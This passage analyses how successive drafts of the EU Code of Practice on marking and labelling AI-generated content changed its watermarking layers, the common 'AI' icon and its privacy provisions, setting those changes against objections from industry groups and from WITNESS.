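The experts had to keep the Code within the AI Act, so in the second draft Bontcheva and colleagues made the measures that went beyond the Act voluntary. The first draft would have required providers to record the chain of AI and human edits behind a file, where technically possible, and to offer deployers a visible label that was on by default. It would also have required companies supplying models to build detectors that work even when a file carries no mark. The second draft made all three optional. In WG2's section, it only recommended staff training and a channel for reporting missing labels, which the first draft would have required.

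The statement contains no list of these measures and no legal reasoning. The experts refer to elements "identified as going beyond the scope" of the Act without saying who identified them. This gap matters because the scope of Article 50 was in dispute.

Instead of writing an opening statement for the final Code, Bontcheva and colleagues define three words in each section. "Will" introduces a measure that signatories must meet, while "encouraged" and "may" introduce voluntary ones. A company can now see at once what it is committing to. But the final Code does not explain the experts' last round of changes, so the reasons for them are partly guesswork.

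The European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026) describes the March text as "streamlined and simplified". That draft has 36 pages, up from 32 in the first, and the final Code has 38. The burden on signatories did fall, mostly because duties became optional.

### The marking rule in three versions

In the first draft, Bontcheva and colleagues called for "multiple layers" of marking without saying how many. Providers would add signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Where these were not enough, providers would also keep a fingerprint or a log. A fingerprint is a short identifier computed from a picture or recording, which the provider can later compare with a suspicious file. A log is a verbatim copy of the output, usually text.

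The second draft required at least two layers, metadata and a watermark, and made fingerprints and logs optional. That third layer had been conditional from the start, so the change was a smaller retreat than it seems. Bontcheva and colleagues also allowed a provider to rely on a single technique in future if independently verified benchmarks showed that it performed at least as well as the two layers.

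That version was unclear about whether a chatbot company had to mark plain text with one layer or two. Plain text cannot carry metadata, and the draft only encouraged providers to offer a signed certificate of the text instead, so the watermark was the only compulsory layer.

In the final Code, Bontcheva and colleagues settled this by making free-form text an exception to the two-layer rule. The rule still applies to audio, images, video and text in a file format that can hold metadata.

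The other exception is for AI systems inside physical products that generate output in a closed environment, mainly to give instructions. A factory machine that guides its operator through a repair might qualify. One layer is enough for such a product if technical measures stop the output from leaving it, for instance through capture or export. Read strictly, this condition is very hard to meet, because an operator with a phone can record almost anything a machine plays or displays. The authorities will presumably have to interpret it more loosely for the exception to be useful.

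### The icon in three versions

In the first draft, WG2 set a firm rule that signatories "will apply a common icon" to deepfakes and to published text that needs a label. Until the EU had one, they could use an interim icon with the letters for artificial intelligence in their own language, such as AI, KI or IA. The icon also had to show whether the content was fully AI-generated or only AI-assisted.

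Because of this two-part taxonomy, WG2 got into questions that the experts had said they would leave to the Commission's guidelines. As examples of AI-assisted content, Bontcheva and colleagues listed beauty filters that change a person's apparent age, colour adjustments that alter skin tone, and noise removal that makes an interview seem to take place somewhere else. A deployer would naturally have read the list as a guide to what needs a label. Aarhus University gives beauty filters as an example of what Bechmann's group had to clarify.

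The second draft dropped the taxonomy and made the common icon voluntary. Bontcheva and colleagues proposed introducing the icon in two steps. The EU would first release a simple, free version with the final Code, and a task force would then work on the interactive version. Deployers could use their own label if it met the design and placement requirements.

WITNESS's *Privacy-First Transparency*, a response to the first draft, had called for removing the taxonomy. WITNESS argued that viewers would struggle to interpret the categories and that deployers could not apply them consistently. It wanted one interactive icon that worked like an information symbol.

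The second draft did not satisfy WITNESS either, because the suggested wording still distinguished "Generated with AI" from "Manipulated with AI". WITNESS objected that without a taxonomy, each deployer would decide for itself which label applied, and the same video could carry different labels on different sites. It urged the chairs to either adopt a neutral icon or define the categories properly.

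In the annex to the final Code, Bontcheva and colleagues offer three optional icons: "AI" with the word "generated", "AI" with the word "modified", and a basic "AI" to which deployers can add their own text or an interactive layer. The experts cite user tests in several member states, where people found the versions with a clear text label easier to notice and understand.

Those tests are a good reason to put words on the icon, but they do not resolve WITNESS's objection, which was as much about the people who apply labels as about those who read them. A wholly synthetic video of a mayor is clearly "generated" and real footage with a new voice is clearly "modified", but two honest newsrooms could disagree about which word fits a video generated from a real photograph of the mayor. The Code leaves common methods for describing AI's involvement to the task force, which signatories are encouraged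 but not obliged to support.

### Objections from industry

CCIA Europe's *AI Act’s Transparency Code Risks User Fatigue and Technical Deadlock, Roundtable Concludes* (2025) sets out an early version of the industry's case. The technology trade association held its roundtable a week before the first draft came out. Experts there pointed out that no single technique was both hard to remove and easy to detect across different systems. CCIA Europe wanted flexible rules that would not tie companies to technology that might soon be obsolete.

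The drafters accepted that no technique is good enough alone, but concluded that providers should combine them. WITNESS supported them and answered the claim that this was infeasible by pointing to products from Adobe, Google and OpenAI that already used several layers. Those products are strong evidence that large companies can do it, but weaker evidence that small ones can. According to CADE, smaller providers and deployers warned in the third round that complex systems would be harder for them to absorb than for large platforms.

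Some of the flexibility came in the final text. According to Digital Watch, WG1's agenda in the third round included benchmarking and possible third-party assessments. The second draft had required independently verified benchmarks from providers that wanted to use alternative techniques. Under the final Code, a provider can rely on its own documented tests until recognised benchmarks exist, although the authorities may review those tests. The experts also dropped a condition that providers could only buy marking tools from suppliers that had signed the Code and demonstrated their compliance. Both changes favour industry, though the first was hard to avoid because recognised benchmarks did not yet exist.

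CCIA Europe's other main concern was label fatigue. Its policy manager, Boniface de Champris, warned that labels would lose all meaning if they had to go on everything "from simple spell-checked emails to photos with a filter". Photos are a better example than emails. Article 50(4) does not cover private correspondence, but the first draft, which came six days later, included some beauty filters in its taxonomy.

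Bechmann had much the same worry, telling Aarhus University that people ignore labels with too much information and that studies had found labels could create unnecessary distrust. She also asked where a label should go so that people see it when they are unsure. The short label with an optional second layer partly addresses these concerns.

CCIA Europe predicted that companies would have at most two months between the final Code and the start of the obligations, and they had 53 days. In the second draft, the experts also cited a tight timeline and said only that they had "endeavoured to examine" some of the additional feedback.

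### Objections on privacy and provenance

WITNESS said the first draft's failure to address privacy was a serious gap. Marks that contain persistent identifiers could let someone trace a video back to the person who made it, which is dangerous for an activist who used an AI tool to disguise a witness's face. The experts responded in the second draft with a rule that, where feasible, a fragment of the content should be enough to detect the watermark, presumably so that people can check a file without uploading all of it.

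WITNESS replied that the safeguards covered watermarks and fingerprints but not metadata, the layer most likely to hold personal details. It proposed leaving such details out unless they were strictly necessary or the user had chosen to include them. The final Code comes close to this. It encourages providers to add richer metadata, but without privacy-sensitive information. If such information is strictly necessary or a user asks for it, it must comply with data protection law and should preferably sit in a separate field. The resemblance suggests that WITNESS's comments had some effect, though others may have asked for the same thing.

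WITNESS had less success with provenance, the record of how a file was made. It wanted the Code to require information about the tools and the order of edits but protect information about people, which would have met the privacy concern without losing the file's history. The experts still kept the whole record optional. They had a reasonable legal case, because Article 50(2) requires output to be detectable as artificial and does not mention its history.

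The last dispute was about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. The first draft would have required companies releasing such models to build a watermark into them during training. WITNESS urged the experts to keep this measure, because private users of these models have no duty to mark content and some of them deliberately spread disinformation. The final Code has no separate measure for this. WITNESS was right that this leaves a gap, but the measure would have closed only part of it, catching careless users more often than the determined ones WITNESS was most worried about. In the first draft's glossary, Bontcheva and colleagues conceded that the security of such a watermark is "inherently limited", because the key has to ship with the model.
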